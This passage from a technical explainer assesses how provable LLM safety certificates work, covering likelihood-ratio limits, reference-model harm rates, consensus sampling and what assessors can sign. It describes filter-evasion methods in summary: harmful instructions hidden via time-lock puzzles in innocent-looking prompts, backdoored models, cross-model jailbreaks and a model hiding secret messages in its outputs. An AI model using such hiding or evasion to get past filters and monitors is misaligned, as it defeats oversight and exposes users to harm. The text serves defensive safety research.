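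This is why VALID's limit grows with length. In the medical test, b = 5.35 separated the two kinds of reply best, with an error rate of about 1% each way. For a 100-token reply, the allowed factor is 2⁵³⁵, or about 10¹⁶¹. The limit for a single forbidden reply can still be tiny, because G gives a long off-topic text an even smaller probability. But the combined limit for all harmful replies of that length is 10¹⁶¹ · G(H), which is useless unless G(H) is below 10⁻¹⁶¹.

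The bound is weakest for short forbidden replies. If G gives each token a probability of one in 1,000, the bound at b = 5.35 is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ for a 20-token reply and about 10⁻⁷ for a five-token reply.

A fixed k also limits how many questions the model can answer. Suppose M questions have different correct replies and the model gives each correct reply 90% of the time. The probabilities of these replies under Q can't add up to more than 1, so 0.9 · M is at most e^k. With k = 7, the model can answer at most 1,218 such questions. For it to answer a billion, k must be at least 20.6, and the one-in-a-billion reference then gives a harm limit of 90%. A reference that doesn't depend on the prompt could therefore suit a service that chooses among a few hundred approved answers, but not a general chatbot.

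### Likelihood ratios and mutual information

A limit on the likelihood ratio also limits mutual information. If the logarithm of P(r|x) / Q(r) is at most k for every prompt x and reply r, then its average over replies to x, which is the KL divergence for that prompt, is also at most k. The channel capacity is therefore at most k nats, and so is the mutual information under any distribution of prompts.

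Low mutual information doesn't guarantee a small k. For the earlier one-in-a-million trigger, the mutual information between the prompt and the harm flag was only 0.00002 bits. But harm is a billion times as likely after that trigger as under a reference that is harmful once in a billion samples, so k must be at least 20.7.

Even limiting the KL divergence for every prompt gives a much weaker guarantee than limiting the likelihood ratio. If the reference again gives a harmful reply one time in a billion, a KL limit of 0.15 nats allows harmful replies about 1% of the time, while the same limit on the log-likelihood ratio allows them at most 1.2 times in a billion. KL divergence averages the log-likelihood ratio over replies, so a rare harmful reply can become ten million times as likely and barely change the average.

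### How to know the reference model's harm rate

The guarantee depends on Q(H), the probability that the reference model produces a harmful reply. Testers can measure it by sampling from the reference model, and no attacker can influence the test because there is no prompt. If all n samples are harmless, Q(H) is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. With k = 7 this gives:

| Harmless samples from the reference | Limit on Q(H) | Limit on harm for every prompt |
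|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | none |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 11% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 0.11% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.00011% |

Generating the samples for the last row would take a lot of compute, but it is possible for a small model. A judge with one false alarm per million would wrongly flag about 3,000 of these samples, and people would have to read them. Missed harm is a worse problem than false alarms, because if the judge overlooks a whole category, such as instructions in an unusual language, the table doesn't apply to that category.

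Angell and colleagues can estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. They steer the model's activations to make harmful replies more common, then weight each harmful reply by how likely it is under the original model. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. These estimates are not upper limits, and a sample can miss a kind of harm that the steered model rarely produces. A Q(H) of 10⁻⁴ would also give only the 11% in the table's second row.

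Emde and colleagues rely on the training data instead. They argue that a guide model never trained on bomb instructions is extremely unlikely to write coherent and correct ones. This is plausible if the data contain no such instructions, but the argument doesn't quantify how unlikely it is.

### A reference that reads the prompt

A general chatbot needs a reference that knows the question. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use several other models for this. The developer assumes that at least s of the models are safe but doesn't need to know which. In each round, the program picks a model at random, samples a reply, and calculates that reply's probability under every model. It accepts the reply with probability

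(average of the s smallest probabilities) ÷ (average of all the probabilities)

If no reply is accepted after R rounds, the method returns no answer. For every prompt and every set of harmful replies, the probability of harm is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. The method is unlikely to accept a reply that only one model would write.

If two of three models are safe and their output distributions overlap by 20%, the program declines at most 0.9^R of the time, or 12% with R = 20. If the safe models produce a harmful reply to this prompt once in a million samples on average, the program's chance of returning one is at most 20 in a million. But if a jailbreak makes both safe models comply half the time, the formula gives 20 × 0.5 = 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some jailbreaks work across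 many models, and expect their method to be more useful against backdoors planted in a minority of them.

Long replies are a problem here too, because even harmless models may rarely assign similar probabilities to a long text. Overlap is more likely for short, tightly specified answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to identify and exclude models that are unsafe for a particular task, and proves that developers can control the risk threshold.

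Kalai and colleagues also prove that if an untrusted model tries to hide a secret message in its reply to a fixed prompt, the mutual information between message and reply is at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 4.4 bits when R = 20. This bound doesn't carry over directly when the prompt varies, because safe models' normal answers can reveal a great deal about the prompt. The limit on harm still holds because it depends on how likely safe models are to give a harmful reply, not on how much information the reply carries.

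### What a certificate counts as harmful

Every certificate assumes a definition of harm. Nazeri and colleagues define harm with an oracle, which can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They also require that any reply with a harmful beginning count as harmful, whatever follows. Under this rule, a reply that opens by quoting a scam email and then explains how to recognise it counts as harmful if the quotation alone would.

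Harm can also depend on the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year." This is a good answer to a question about tax reports but bad advice on how often to shower. The guide calculates probability from the reply alone, so the result is the same for both questions. The guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID can therefore keep a medical chatbot on the topic of medicine, but it probably can't keep its medical advice safe.

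### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball and colleagues proved that filters have a limit that better training can't remove. Their main construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. The attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle and encodes the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to open the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs for much less time can't open the puzzle or distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

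The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that the model behaves in this unusual way. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a slower filter fails, as long as it can't break the encryption. For outputs, Ball and colleagues construct a model whose harmful replies look like ordinary ones to any efficient filter, including one that runs longer than the model. They concede that their models may seem contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked just as artificial. They conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters outside the model alone.

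This doesn't contradict the certificate for erase-and-check, which covers only requests that the filter flags in their bare form.

A likelihood-ratio limit can hold even where a text filter fails, because it uses the model's probabilities as well as the text. If a model strongly favours replies that the reference would almost never write, the ratio is high, and the program rejects them even if they look ordinary. Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images, with one of three sources hiding a 67-bit number in each picture. The pictures looked normal, but the program returned none of them in 30 trials at each setting. (With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as 12%.)

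However, an assessor who can't recognise the harmful replies can't measure Q(H) and has to assume that it is small. The probabilities must also be the ones the model samples from, so the developer can't accept figures from an untrusted model's supplier without checking them.

### What an assessor can sign

| Evidence | Statement it supports |
|---|---|
| 300 independent attacks, no harmful reply | "With 95% confidence, attacks drawn from this collection succeed at most 1% of the time, according to this judge." |
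| An adaptive attack that failed | "These testers did not break the defence with this method and budget." |
| Low mutual information between prompt and reply | "On this distribution of prompts, replies reveal at most this much about the prompt on average." |
| Erase-and-check with d = 20 | "If the filter flags a request by itself, it also flags the request with up to 20 tokens appended." |
| SmoothLLM | "If an attack is at least this fragile, the vote blocks it with at least this probability, according to this judge." |
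| VALID | "No prompt makes any single reply on this list more likely than ε." |
| A whole-reply likelihood limit with a measured reference | "With 95% confidence, no prompt produces a harmful reply with probability above e^k times this limit on Q(H), if the judge recognises all harm." |
| Consensus sampling | "For every prompt, harm is at most R times as likely as the average for the s safest models on that prompt." |

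The assessor should name the exact version of the system in each statement. A new model or sampling temperature invalidates the test results. The erase-and-check statement still holds because it depends only on the filter, and the likelihood limit still holds as long as the program keeps enforcing the same k against the same reference.
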